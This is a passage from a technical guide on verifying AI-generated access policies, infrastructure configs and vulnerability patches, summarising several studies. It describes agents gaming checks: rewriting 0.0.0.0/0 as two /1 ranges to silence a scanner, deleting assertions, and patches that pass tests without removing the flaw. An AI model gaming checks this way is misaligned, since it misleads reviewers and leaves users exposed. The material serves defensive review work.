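Moving the business-hours condition into a single `permit` rule would allow exactly the same requests. The `forbid` rule has the advantage of also overriding any `permit` rule that somebody adds later, but this means that a later exception, say for emergency payments, won't work until somebody changes the `forbid` rule too.

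The solver assumes that the facts in a request are true. The application has to tell Cedar whether the request came from the corporate network. If it determines this from a header that the client can set, as the rate limiter in the previous section did, an attacker can claim to be on that network, and Cedar will correctly apply the policy to false information.

### What models get wrong when they write policies

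Zhou and colleagues graded the policies using a list of checks for each set of requirements. A ceiling check fails if the policy allows a request beyond a stated limit. A floor check fails if the policy refuses a request that it must allow. A liveness check fails if the policy refuses every request of a kind that should sometimes succeed. Each set of requirements had between seven and eight checks on average, and a policy had to pass all of them to count as correct.

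GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.9% of the 375 sets and a correct policy for 33.6%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar for all of them and a correct policy for 30.7%. Both passed more than two thirds of the individual checks, so a typical incorrect policy had most of its rules right. Astra's policies failed 35.7% of the checks against allowing too much access, an error users don't report, and 20.3% of those against allowing too little. For Opus 5, the figures were 39.6% and 12.4%.

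These scores may be somewhat too low. GPT-5.5 helped write both the requirements and the checks, and people reviewed only a sample of them. If a requirement is ambiguous, a policy based on another reasonable reading fails the checks. GPT-5.5's own results may reflect this. It wrote valid Cedar less often than Astra, but 46% of its valid policies were correct, compared with 34% of Astra's, although Astra is the newer and stronger model. Zhou and colleagues left GPT-5.5 out of their main comparison because it helped build the test.

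Counterexamples can help models repair their policies. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on several thousand correct examples, after which it got 42.9% of the policies right. A second attempt raised this to 45.3% when they told the model only that a policy had failed, and to 64.0% when they gave it the failed checks and the solver's counterexamples. They did not try this with Astra or Opus 5.

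Models also write policies in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a program that makes access decisions for other software. Rego is harder to analyse with a solver, partly because a policy can call built-in functions, including one that fetches data over the network. Teams therefore rely more on tests. Take the requirement that patients may view their own records:

```rego
default allow := false

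allow if {
    input.subject.role == "patient"
    input.action == "view"
    input.resource.type == "record"
}
```

The policy lets every patient view every record because it lacks the line `input.resource.owner == input.subject.id`. This is the same error as a missing ownership check in application code.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, looked for such omissions. They gave Claude 372 access requirements, one at a time, with a single short prompt. It returned a policy for only 77, and the security results cover only those. Of the policies meant to deny something, 62.5% were wrong. The condition on ownership was missing from 60% of the policies that needed one, and the condition on a record's status, such as "pending", was missing from 44% of the policies that needed one.

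The percentages are based on very few policies: five of eight denials, three of five ownership conditions and four of nine status conditions. For the denials, the 95% range is about 24% to 91%. The study shows that these omissions happen but gives only a rough idea of how often.

A generated denial can fail if it relies only on a default. For example, a model asked for a policy that bars nurses from changing prescriptions might write only `default allow := false`. On its own, that policy refuses everyone. But if another file allows all medical staff to change prescriptions, nothing in the generated policy stops the nurses. A prohibition needs an explicit `deny` rule, and the software that combines the files has to give that rule priority.

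Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's own system first splits each requirement into parts, such as the person, the action and the condition. It then checks the generated policy for the conditions that models tend to drop. If the requirement contains "their own", for example, the policy must compare the owner with the user. The system's output contained all five ownership conditions and all nine status conditions, and seven of the eight denials were right. Since the system checks for the same omissions that the study counts, these results are little evidence of how well it catches other kinds, such as a missing time limit.

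### Asking a model what a policy allows

A reviewer who can't read a policy may ask a model to explain it. Vatsa and colleagues tested how reliable such explanations are on 587 AWS policies. A model first explained each policy in English. In a fresh session, it rebuilt the policy from the explanation alone, and a solver compared the result with the original. The model also had to predict whether the original policy would allow each of 20 requests, ten that should succeed and ten that should fail.

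Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, predicted between 59.1% and 67.9% of these decisions correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

They did much better at rebuilding the policies, though the paper gives the share that matched the original as 86.4% to 93.7% in one sentence and 36.0% to 93.7% in another. The first range seems to leave out Claude, which the paper describes as an outlier. Models without reasoning matched the original in 15.4% to 45.8% of cases.

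A model can rebuild a policy by translating each statement into English and back, even if it cannot predict which requests the policy allows. Prediction requires working out how the statements combine. A fluent and complete explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model would judge a particular request correctly.

Claude's explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar, even though many of the rebuilt policies were not equivalent to the originals. If a reviewer asks for explanations of the old and new policies and the explanations agree, the policies may still grant different access.

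Researchers made most of the 587 policies by altering 41 policies from user forums, so they were not 587 independent cases. The models are also old by now, and the best of them, Grok 3, dates from early 2025. A newer model may predict more decisions correctly, but a solver will still give an exact answer.

### Recovering the rules from existing software

Many applications have no written requirements to give a model. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the access rules from the software itself. They collected 228 public projects that use Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA (which derives access from relationships such as "owner of" or "member of"). Depending on the language, 41% to 56% of the projects' existing policies failed the language's own validity check, so the researchers did not treat them as correct answers.

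Their system searches a project's code, comments and documentation for passages about access, and one model writes a policy from them. If the policy is invalid, the model repairs it using the error messages. A model from another company reads the same passages and writes test requests, each with an expected answer. After repair, at least 99% of the policies were valid. The policies returned the expected answer for more than 98% of the test requests for OpenFGA, 82% to 87% for Cedar and 76% to 80% for Rego.

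Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge that the policy and the tests may share mistakes, because both come from the same passages. Their procedure for correcting the tests adds to the problem. A model rereads the evidence, and may change the expected answer, only when a policy and a test disagree, so a mistake common to both remains. People reviewed a sample of 390 tests and judged between 91.5% and 96.9% of them correct, which limits how common such mistakes can be.

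The larger difficulty is that the evidence describes what the software does. Where the sources conflict, the system's instructions give priority to the code. If the code lacks an ownership check, that fault may become a rule in the recovered policy. In one project, a bookshop, publishers may view their own books. According to a comment in the code, a publisher called Dante may also open one of William's books. The expected answer in one generated test was a refusal, but the system changed it to "allow" because of the comment. Only somebody who knows the business can tell whether the comment records a real agreement or is left over from a demonstration.

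A recovered policy is still useful as a draft. The system took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57 per project, and it records which lines of the project support each expected answer. A person can use those references to confirm or reject each rule.

### The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox

Vatsa and colleagues argue that generating policies with a model leads to what they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. If an administrator has a complete and unambiguous specification, existing tools can turn it into a policy, and the model is unnecessary. If the specification is incomplete or ambiguous, the administrator has nothing to verify the model's interpretation against.

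*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with GPT-4, in which a software engineer described 47 policies in loose English and then again in a strict format. From the loose descriptions, GPT-4 mostly wrote policies that allowed some requests the original refused and refused some that it allowed. From the strict format, most of its policies were right. But the strict format consisted of lines such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, so the engineer had already practically written the policy.

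A specification can be incomplete and still be useful. The rule "No payments outside business hours" doesn't cover invoices or networks, but a solver can check it against every possible request, and the faulty payment policy fails. Some limits apply to almost everyone. An extension of Zelkova checks whether a policy blocks public access, without the customer having to specify anything else.

Upper limits need some lower limits beside them, since a policy that refuses everything satisfies every upper limit. With both kinds, the solver can also find requests that nobody has decided on. Suppose the company has written down only two properties:

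- Nobody may issue a payment outside business hours.
- A finance manager must be able to pay an approved invoice during business hours.

The correct payment policy satisfies both properties. A reviewer can then use the solver to find a request that the policy allows but the second property does not require. The solver will return a request by a finance manager in the office to pay an unapproved invoice during business hours. Somebody at the company can say whether this is the intended exception or a mistake. If it is intended, they add it to the list of required access and run the solver again, repeating this until it finds no more unexplained permissions.

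This procedure partly answers the second half of the paradox, because people often recognise an unwanted request when they see one, even if they never thought to forbid it. The first half is also weaker than it looks, because checking a few short properties is usually easier than writing a policy that satisfies all of them. But Vatsa and colleagues are right about any access that no property covers and no person reviews. If the model had left out the invoice condition, the policy would still have satisfied both properties, and only the search for unexplained permissions would have revealed the mistake.

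Written properties can also help the model write correct policies. Zhou and colleagues gave their trained 9B model 256 sets of requirements from one fictional organisation, whose rules differed from those in the model's training examples. It wrote 7.8% of the policies correctly from the requirements alone and 58.2% when it also received the list of checks. Some improvement was to be expected because the score was based on the same checks, but a company that has written down its properties can give them to a model too.

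### Showing people what a policy allows

To recognise unwanted access, a reviewer needs to see what a policy allows in a readable form. Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer for this purpose. The tool translates a policy into a formula and then into an automaton, a kind of flow diagram that accepts exactly the resource names the policy allows. From the automaton it extracts a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. For the musician's policy, this pattern is correct but more than 4,000 characters long. A language model rewrites it as a short pattern that covers the MP3 files in one folder and the text files in another.

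The tool checks the model's short pattern against the long one it rewrites. It divides the number of names that both patterns match by the number that at least one of them matches. If this similarity is below the user's threshold, the tool shows the long pattern instead. On 546 AWS policies, the short pattern matched exactly the same names as the long one in 497 cases and had no overlap with it in 27. These figures use the best of five attempts by the model.

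With a similarity threshold below 1, a pattern can pass even though it omits a sensitive file. Suppose a policy allows `project-data/*` and one other file, `payroll/salaries.csv`, and the short pattern leaves out the payroll file. About 10^172 names of up to 100 characters, the limit in the AWS tests, begin with `project-data/`. The similarity is then 10^172 divided by 10^172 + 1, which exceeds any threshold below 1. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 where security is critical, but ordinary computer arithmetic would round this similarity to exactly 1, so the tool has to compare exact counts to catch the missing file.

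Even an exact summary is incomplete because it lists resources but not who may use them or which actions are allowed. The same summary could describe a policy for reading files and a policy for deleting them.

The researchers recruited 41 software engineers and graduate students to test whether the summaries help. Each participant first worked from the policy's raw text, then repeated the tasks with the tool. In the first task, one broad statement among several narrow ones opened every storage area. In the second, participants compared two versions of a policy and listed which paths had become accessible and which had become inaccessible.

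| Question | Correct with raw text | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name one exposed path outside the intended area | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| List the paths that the change opened | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| List the paths that the change closed | 39.0% | 92.7% |

The rise from 39% to 93% on the hardest question shows that the tool prevents false alarms. The two policy versions in that task allowed exactly the same requests, so the right answer to both questions about the change was "none". The participants who failed had reported changes that didn't exist, and a plain solver comparison would have shown them that the policies were equivalent. The results on the first question are better evidence that the tool helps people notice dangerous access. With the raw text, 16 of the 41 participants failed to describe the full exposure, and with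 the tool none failed.

Everyone used the tool second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers estimated the effect of practice from the question about an exposed path, where the improvement was small enough to be chance. They assumed that practice explained all of that improvement, which would mean that half of those who had failed the question got it right on a second look. At that rate, about 28 of the 41 participants would have answered the hardest question correctly with practice alone, compared with the 38 who did so with the tool.

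### Infrastructure and network configuration

Models also write the configuration files from which tools such as Terraform build a company's servers, storage and networks. Teams usually check these files with a scanner that looks for known bad settings. They can also write their own rules in Rego and use Open Policy Agent to reject a Terraform configuration that breaks them before it goes live.

A repair can satisfy a scanner without removing the fault. Suppose this setting lets anyone on the internet connect to a server's administration port:

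```hcl
ingress {
  from_port   = 22
  to_port     = 22
  protocol    = "tcp"
  cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
}
```

The range `0.0.0.0/0` covers every address in the older and still common internet address format, IPv4. A scanner reports it, and an agent that has to make the report go away replaces the last setting:

```hcl
  cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/1", "128.0.0.0/1"]
```

Each new range covers half of all IPv4 addresses, so together they still cover all of them. A scanner that searches for the text `0.0.0.0/0` will pass the file.

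The reviewer can detect the false repair with the formula for comparing policies. Let P1 be the old configuration and P2 the new one. If the repair had closed any access, at least one request would satisfy "P1 and not P2", but none does. The reviewer should also confirm that the new configuration refuses the connection the scanner warned about, because a repair can close some access and leave the dangerous part open.

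The comparison has to include every setting that applies to the server. On AWS, these settings belong to security groups, which are lists of permitted connections. A server can have several, and it accepts a connection if any of them permits it. An agent may correctly narrow the group that the scanner reported while a second group keeps the same port open to everyone. The running system can also differ from the files if somebody has changed a setting by hand, so the reviewer should compare the settings in force.

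Firewalls control what traffic may pass between networks. Unlike AWS policies and Cedar, many of them check their rules from top to bottom and apply the first one that matches. In this example, the company's staff should be able to reach a database, but visitors on the guest network should not.

| Rule | From | To | Port | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `10.0.0.0/8` (whole company) | `10.20.0.5` (database) | 5432 | allow |
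| 2 | `10.9.0.0/16` (guest network) | anywhere | any | deny |
| 3 | anywhere | anywhere | any | deny |

In Cedar, the prohibition in rule 2 would override rule 1. In this firewall, the guest network is part of the company's address range, so a guest's connection to the database matches rule 1 and the firewall never checks rule 2. Someone used to one language can easily make this mistake in the other, and each rule looks reasonable by itself. Putting rule 2 first fixes the problem.

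Random testing would probably miss an error that lets the guest network reach the database. The guest network has 65,536 of the 16.8 million addresses in the company's range, or one in 256. If a tester picks 100 company addresses at random and tries to reach the database from each, the chance that none is on the guest network is about 68%.

A solver can handle the order of the rules with a small change to the formula. An allow rule takes effect only if the connection matches it and none of the rules above it. The reviewer then asks for an allowed connection from the guest network, and the solver returns one, such as a connection from `10.9.0.1` to the database.

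A firewall filters only the traffic that passes through it. If a router sends some connections around the firewall, guests may reach the database even though the firewall's rules are correct. To check the whole network, the reviewer needs a formula for each path. A path allows a connection only if every device on it does, and the connection reaches the database if at least one path allows it.

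## Checking generated patches for known vulnerabilities

Developers usually accept a patch for a known vulnerability if the program's existing tests still pass and the proof of concept (PoC), the input or script that triggered the vulnerability, no longer works. Such a patch is called plausible, but it may still be wrong. On a benchmark of 209 vulnerabilities, 42% of the plausible patches failed the tests that the programs' developers had written for their own fixes.

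### Why a wrong patch can pass

The existing tests did not catch the vulnerability in the first place, so they provide little evidence that it is gone. The PoC does test for it, but with one input. Suppose the document server still has the path filter that accepts every path starting with the characters `/srv/files`, and somebody reports that `../files-private/salaries.csv` gets through. An agent might offer any of these patches:

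```python
# Patch A: refuse the reported folder
if not path.startswith(ROOT) or "files-private" in path:
    raise PermissionError(name)

# Patch B: refuse names that go up a folder
if not path.startswith(ROOT) or ".." in name:
    raise PermissionError(name)

# Patch C: end the comparison at a folder boundary
if path != ROOT and not path.startswith(ROOT + "/"):
    raise PermissionError(name)
```

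All three stop the PoC and pass the filter's four original refusal tests, but only C is right.

| Requested name | Correct answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `../files-private/salaries.csv` (the PoC) | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| `../files-old/salaries.csv` | refuse | **accept** | refuse | refuse |
| `/srv/files-private/salaries.csv` | refuse | refuse | **accept** | refuse |
| `reports/../notes.txt` | accept | accept | **refuse** | accept |
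| `reports/files-private.txt` | accept | **refuse** | accept | accept |

Patches A and B each leave a way out of the folder, and each refuses a file that users are entitled to read.

People also write incomplete patches. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes one in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the target folder. In 2016 the project added a check that the file's full path starts with the folder's path. This check has the same flaw as the document server's filter. If the target folder was called `target`, a file could still land in a neighbouring folder called `target_EVIL`. The project fixed this more than nine years later.

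A patch can also create a new flaw. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that needed several patches, describes a fix that added a check on device names. The check was faulty and introduced a vulnerability, which the developers had to fix in a later patch.

### The PHP range() case

Many proof-of-concept exploits make a program crash, and the usual test of a patch is whether the patched program still crashes when the exploit is run again. A patch can pass this test by replacing the crash with an error message, even if the program should have returned a result.

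Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, give an example from the programming language PHP. Its `range()` function lists the numbers or characters between two endpoints. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

```c
if (start_type >= STRING || end_type >= STRING) {
    if (start_type + end_type < 2 * STRING) {
        goto handle_numeric_inputs;
    }
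    /* read both arguments as text */
}
```

PHP represents a decimal number's type as 5, a string's as 6 and an array's as 7. The inner condition should send the call to the numeric code if either argument is not a string. It relies on the type numbers of two strings adding up to 12 and those of every mixture of types adding up to less.

The call that crashed was `range(9.9, '0')`. Yu and colleagues describe the 7 as an array, but this function also uses 7 to mark a single-digit string, because `'0'` could mean a number or a character.

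| Call | Sum of types | How the code treats it | How it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range('a', 'e')` | 6 + 6 = 12 | as text | as text |
| `range(9.9, 'a')` | 5 + 6 = 11 | as numbers | as numbers |
| `range(9.9, '0')` | 5 + 7 = 12 | as text | as numbers |

In the last case, the program treats 9.9 as if it were the location of some text in memory, and crashes.

PHP's developers replaced the addition with two separate comparisons:

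```c
if (start_type < STRING || end_type < STRING) {
```

Because 5 is less than 6, the call now goes to the numeric code. The generated patch left the addition unchanged and added a check just before the line that crashed. The check reports an error unless both arguments are strings.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP's specification allows a mixture of numbers and strings, so `range(9.9, '0')` should return ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The developers added a test that checks that this call returns those numbers. Their own patch passes, but the generated one fails because it rejects the call. The new test uses an input much like the PoC's but has a better oracle, since it checks for the right answer instead of the absence of a crash.

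### How often plausible patches are wrong

Yu and colleagues built the benchmark PVBench from 209 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects written in C and C++. The developers had added at least one new test along with each fix. Three repair systems (PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent) tried to patch every vulnerability five times with GPT-4.1 and five times with Claude Sonnet 4.

Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the PoC and passed the old tests. The developers' new tests rejected 1,250 of these, or 42.3%. The share rejected ranged from 32% to 50% across the six combinations of system and model.

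Yu and colleagues compared the rejected patches with the developers' fixes and found that 680 broke the program's specified behaviour, as in the PHP case, 515 changed the wrong part of the program, and 55 followed poor coding practice. The 42% figure therefore does not show how many patches left the program open to attack.

A generated patch for a crash in Python's `ast` module, which represents programs as data, changed the wrong part of the code. Python crashed if a user deleted a mandatory list called `_fields` and then created an object that needed it. The generated patch added a check to the general-purpose function where the crash happened, so Python can still create invalid objects, and other code may fail when it uses one. The developers instead changed the code that creates the object so that it stops if the list is missing.

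One of the patches with poor coding practice contained a check that might disappear before the program reaches its users. It was meant to detect when the sum of two numbers is too large to store:

```cpp
int64_t End = Offset + Size;
if (End > Offset) { /* no overflow, so continue */ }
```

The C++ standard does not define what happens when such a sum overflows, so a compiler may assume it never does. Since `Size` is positive here, the condition would then always be true, and the compiler may delete the check to make the program faster. The patch could therefore work in a test build and fail in the optimised version.

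Passing the developers' new tests is better evidence that a patch is correct, but not proof. Of the 1,702 patches that passed, Yu and colleagues judged 74.4% equivalent to the developers' fix. Most of the rest were slower or harder to understand, but 172, about 10% of those that passed, evaded a check instead of fixing the fault. For example, some deleted an assertion (a line that stops the program if something is wrong) or reserved far more memory than the program needed. Together with the 1,250 rejected patches, that makes 1,422 wrong patches, or 48% of the patches that met the usual rule.

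Generating more patches and keeping one that passes the new tests would not have solved the problem. For 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities, at least one patch met the usual rule, but none passed the new tests in up to 30 attempts.

The models date from 2025, and today's would probably write more correct patches. PVBench consists mostly of memory errors and other faults that crash a program, so its percentages may not apply to a missing ownership check. The usual rule would be at least as weak there, because that flaw doesn't cause a crash.

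### Six difficult vulnerabilities

A widely reported study by the password management company 1Password, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), tested newer models on harder cases. It used six vulnerabilities in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. 1Password chose vulnerabilities whose complete fixes needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. It also chose recent ones, so that the models were unlikely to recall the published fixes. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) that models often recall published code for ordinary bug fixes and small features.

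GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability. After excluding 400 attempts in which the model had looked for the published fix, the researchers graded 6,080 patches.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour unchanged | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability not fixed, new vulnerability added, or both | 53.9% |

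Most of the failures were incomplete fixes. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that 49.3% of all patches left at least one way to exploit the original flaw. The models' patches often fixed the path that the PoC used but left open a parallel path to the same flaw.

The changes in behaviour included refusing valid inputs and replacing a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones. The second change also means that unlisted values are no longer denied by default.

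According to Underhill, 37.5% of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile, meaning they blocked the way to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. If that share was the same among the clean fixes, about 16% of all patches were both clean and robust, close to the 17% that 1Password gives for robust fixes.

Both models often wrote a fragile fix of this kind for Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java. The vulnerable code passed user input to an evaluator, which runs text as program code. The models escaped certain characters in the input, marking them as ordinary text, but the right fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run dangerous code.

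A small Python example shows why the difference matters. This function checks whether a document comes from the country the user typed:

```python
def matches(document, value):
    safe = value.replace("'", "\\'")
    return eval("country == '" + safe + "'", {}, document)
```

`eval` runs text as Python code. Without the `replace`, a user could type `' or attack() #`. The quotation mark would end the string, and Python would run `attack()`, which stands for any harmful command. The `replace` puts a backslash before each quotation mark, so Python treats the mark as part of the string. The PoC fails, and a search for "Côte d'Ivoire" still works.

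But the attacker can type `\' or attack() #`. The function adds its own backslash, and Python reads the two backslashes as one ordinary character. The quotation mark then ends the text again and the attack works. Removing the evaluator avoids the problem for every input:

```python
def matches(document, value):
    return document["country"] == value
```

### How guidance affected the results

1Password's figures for how much guidance helps are confusing. After an October 2026 update, the company says 31% of patches were clean fixes when the model received correct guidance, and 15% when the guidance was wrong. In August, Underhill reported success rates of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance.

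The August figures probably count every patch that removed the vulnerability, including those that wrongly changed other behaviour, while the 31% counts only clean fixes. The overall results fit this explanation, since 26.0% and 20.1% add up to 46.1%. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives a similar overall success rate of 47%.

However, the figure for wrong guidance is 15% in both versions, so 1Password may now be comparing clean fixes in one group with all fixes in the other. The August figures use one measure throughout and show a much larger effect, with a wrong diagnosis far worse than no diagnosis. Underhill also reports that the most detailed prompts raised the success rate from 51.8% to 76.3% but did little to prevent new vulnerabilities.

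### Criticism of the study

The 26% figure is too uncertain to use as a general success rate. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026) is a hostile blog post, but its main evidence comes from the researchers' paper. According to the post, the two models tested also graded the patches, and their grades agreed with the researchers' reviews only 65.9% of the time.

The models also graded patches for the Linux vulnerability against a faulty reference. It was the maintainers' first fix, which contained a new bug that the maintainers corrected in their next change. Of the 783 generated patches for this vulnerability, 248 had the same bug, and the models caught 24 of them. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of all patches that introduced a new vulnerability from the published 4.5% to about 8%. For the Chrome vulnerability, the models passed many patches that had moved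 the flaw elsewhere.

These mistakes made the patches look better than they were, although other grading errors may have made them look worse. flyingpenguin also objects that the study has no human comparison. The Linux maintainers' own first fix was defective, so expecting a perfect score would be unfair.

*FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) adds that the paper contains arithmetic errors and overlooks earlier research on patching.

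The study also covers only six vulnerabilities, which is a small sample even with many patches for each, and success varied considerably between them. All six were complex, so the average vulnerability is probably easier to fix. 1Password acknowledges that its default tool settings and cost limits may have held the models back, and says it deliberately made the possibility of wrong guidance part of the test. The average attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so a team with an important vulnerability could afford to give an agent much more time. CyberScoop notes that the study left out newer models with stronger security skills.

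The generated patches are good evidence of how models fail. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, describes models that fixed only some of the vulnerable paths or added checks that satisfied the tests without removing the cause of the vulnerability. Yu and colleagues used developers' tests and manual comparison and found the same kinds of error in different programs.

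### Omission, introduction and inadequacy

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on Python tasks that involved either writing new code or repairing known vulnerabilities. In 1,030 valid runs, they confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code passed its functional checks but was insecure. They sorted these failures by what the agent did wrong.

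| Type of failure | Share | Example on the document server |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: a necessary protection is missing | 48.2% | The export route still doesn't check who owns a document |
| Introduction: the agent adds a new vulnerability | 30.6% | The patch writes users' passwords to a log file |
| Inadequacy: the protection is incomplete | 21.2% | Patch A blocks only one neighbouring folder |

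In one real case, an agent had to repair a program that built a shell command from user input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous command. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

The three types are a useful checklist, but the percentages are weak evidence about current agents because all seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model. The researchers found candidates with a static analyser and a score based on text patterns, such as user input near a command that runs code. They reviewed only the code these methods flagged, and one author did most of the reviewing. A missing ownership check has no suspicious pattern to flag, so the true share of omissions could be higher.

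### Better results

Models do well on small, standard repairs. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026), the strongest model repaired 90% of a set of short insecure programs. Repairs were most reliable when there was one well-known answer, such as replacing a weak password hash with a strong one. The study scored each repair by searching its text for the insecure pattern and the secure replacement. It did not run the programs, so the repairs counted in the 90% may not work or resist an attack.

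*Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (Cheng, 2026) had models find and repair vulnerabilities in web applications, tested the results, and let the models try again. The extra rounds helped more consistently on single files than on whole projects.

Open-source maintainers will accept generated patches from a team of human specialists. The security company Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on a programme to repair open-source projects. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed changes on GitHub and 37 patches that maintainers had accepted. These numbers include new tests, security tools and features, so they aren't a success rate for generated security fixes.

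Iranmanesh and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for better verification. In their system, P2Patch, one agent writes an attack that works on the original program, and a second agent changes the program until the attack fails. The first agent then looks for a different attack on the same weakness in the patched program. Every later version of the patch must block all the attacks that have succeeded so far. Separate software runs the attacks, so neither agent can declare success on its own.

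In tests on 101 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacking agent found another working attack in 41% of runs after the patch had stopped the first. A team that tested only the original proof-of-concept attack would have accepted those patches.

To score the final patches, the researchers used a separate collection of attacks that the agents had not seen.

| Attacks in the separate collection | Blocked after one attempt by Claude Code | Blocked after P2Patch |
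|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix stops | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Attacks that still work after the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

The second row shows that a generated patch can protect against attacks that the official one misses. The projects later closed 14 of those gaps. But even with P2Patch, about 15% of the attacks that the official fix stops still succeeded. Even if P2Patch's attacking agent finds nothing, another attacker with more time or a different idea may still succeed.

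### Tests that reject a good patch

A strict test can also reject a patch that works. CVE-Bench's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* reports results for five models on 20 real vulnerabilities. It was corrected in May 2026 because five of the security tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected one. With the corrected tests, each model's success rate rose by three to seven percentage points. The models' ranking stayed the same, but some differences between them became statistically significant.

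PVBench may have the same problem, since its tests come from the developers' own fixes. Yu and colleagues sorted every rejected patch into one of three kinds of mistake, with no category for valid alternative fixes. If some of the rejected patches were valid, the 42.3% figure is too high.

The refusal tests for the path filter could make this mistake too. They require `locate` to raise a `PermissionError`, so they would reject a patch that makes `locate` return `None` and the server reply "not found". A better test sends the request to the server and checks that the reply doesn't contain the salaries. A second test should request a permitted file and check that the reply contains its contents.

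A test should require a particular response only if the documentation specifies it or other programs depend on it. PHP's documentation says `range()` accepts mixed arguments, so the developers were right to require the ten numbers in their test. When a patch fails a security test, the reviewer should find out which rule it broke. If the patch broke no rule and only differs from the official fix, the test needs correcting.

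### A procedure for checking a patch

The order of these steps matters, because each one supplies something that a later step needs.

1. Reproduce the attack on the unpatched program and look for its effect, such as the contents of `salaries.csv` in the server's reply. Run the same attack on the patched program and record whether it worked, failed or was inconclusive. Iranmanesh and colleagues count a timeout or a failed build as inconclusive, because a program that isn't running also appears to block every attack. Sending an ordinary request straight afterwards shows whether the server was working.

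2. Find the root cause and write it down in a sentence. For the path filter, it is that the comparison doesn't end at a folder boundary. Patches A and B leave that comparison as it was, which is a reason to distrust them. If a model is going to write the patch, confirm the diagnosis before including it in the prompt, given how badly wrong guidance affected the models in 1Password's study.

3. Search for variants. Start by changing the input, for example with a different neighbouring folder, a full path or encoded characters. Then look for other routes to the same operation and for copies of the faulty code, like the three pages that the first wger repair missed. Finally, give the patched program to a fresh agent with a fixed amount of time to break it. Keep every successful attack as a test and run all of them again after the last change, since a later repair can reopen an earlier hole.

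4. Test the expected behaviour. Use the documentation to decide what the program should do with the PoC's input and with valid inputs close to it. Developers often make such tests by running the correctly patched program and recording its output. With a generated patch, somebody has to approve that output first. Recording what the generated PHP patch did, for example, would have made the wrong error message the expected answer.

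5. Compare the old and new versions on many generated inputs, using the optimised build that users will run. Meta (2025) combines fuzzing with differential testing in this way in AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for generated patches. Every difference should have an explanation in the rule from step 2. With patch B, the comparison would show that the server now refuses `reports/../notes.txt`, which the rule allows. Run the property test for the path filter as well, in case both versions accept the same forbidden path.

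6. Have a person who knows the program review the patch together with the results. The reviewer should look for things that tests can miss, such as a deleted assertion, a much larger memory buffer, a new list of forbidden values or a filter in front of an unsafe evaluator. The reviewer should also be able to explain why the original fault can no longer occur. For patch C, the explanation is that every accepted path is either the folder itself or begins with the folder's name and a slash. If the only explanation is that the PoC has stopped working, the patch should go back to its author.

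## Review by people, static analysers and language models

Static analysers, people and language models can review code and find faults on inputs that nobody has tested, but all three miss a lot. In a 2026 study of generated code, the analyser CodeQL missed 66% of the vulnerabilities. The best language models missed about 30% to 70% in recent tests, depending on the task. The rate for experienced human reviewers is less certain.

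### How a static analyser traces data

Most security rules in a static analyser look for a path from attacker-controlled data to an operation that hostile data can make dangerous. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), CodeQL turns the program into a database that records how values move through the code, then queries it for particular kinds of path.

Suppose the document server has this search function:

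```python
def search():
    word = request.args["q"]
    query = "SELECT title FROM documents WHERE title LIKE '%" + word + "%'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The analyser's rule lists `request.args` as untrusted. The analyser follows the value into `word` and from there into `query`, which contains it. The rule also lists `db.execute` as dangerous, because it runs text as a database command. Nothing on the path makes the search term harmless, so the analyser reports an SQL injection. The usual repair sends the term to the database separately from the command:

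```python
    query = "SELECT title FROM documents WHERE title LIKE ?"
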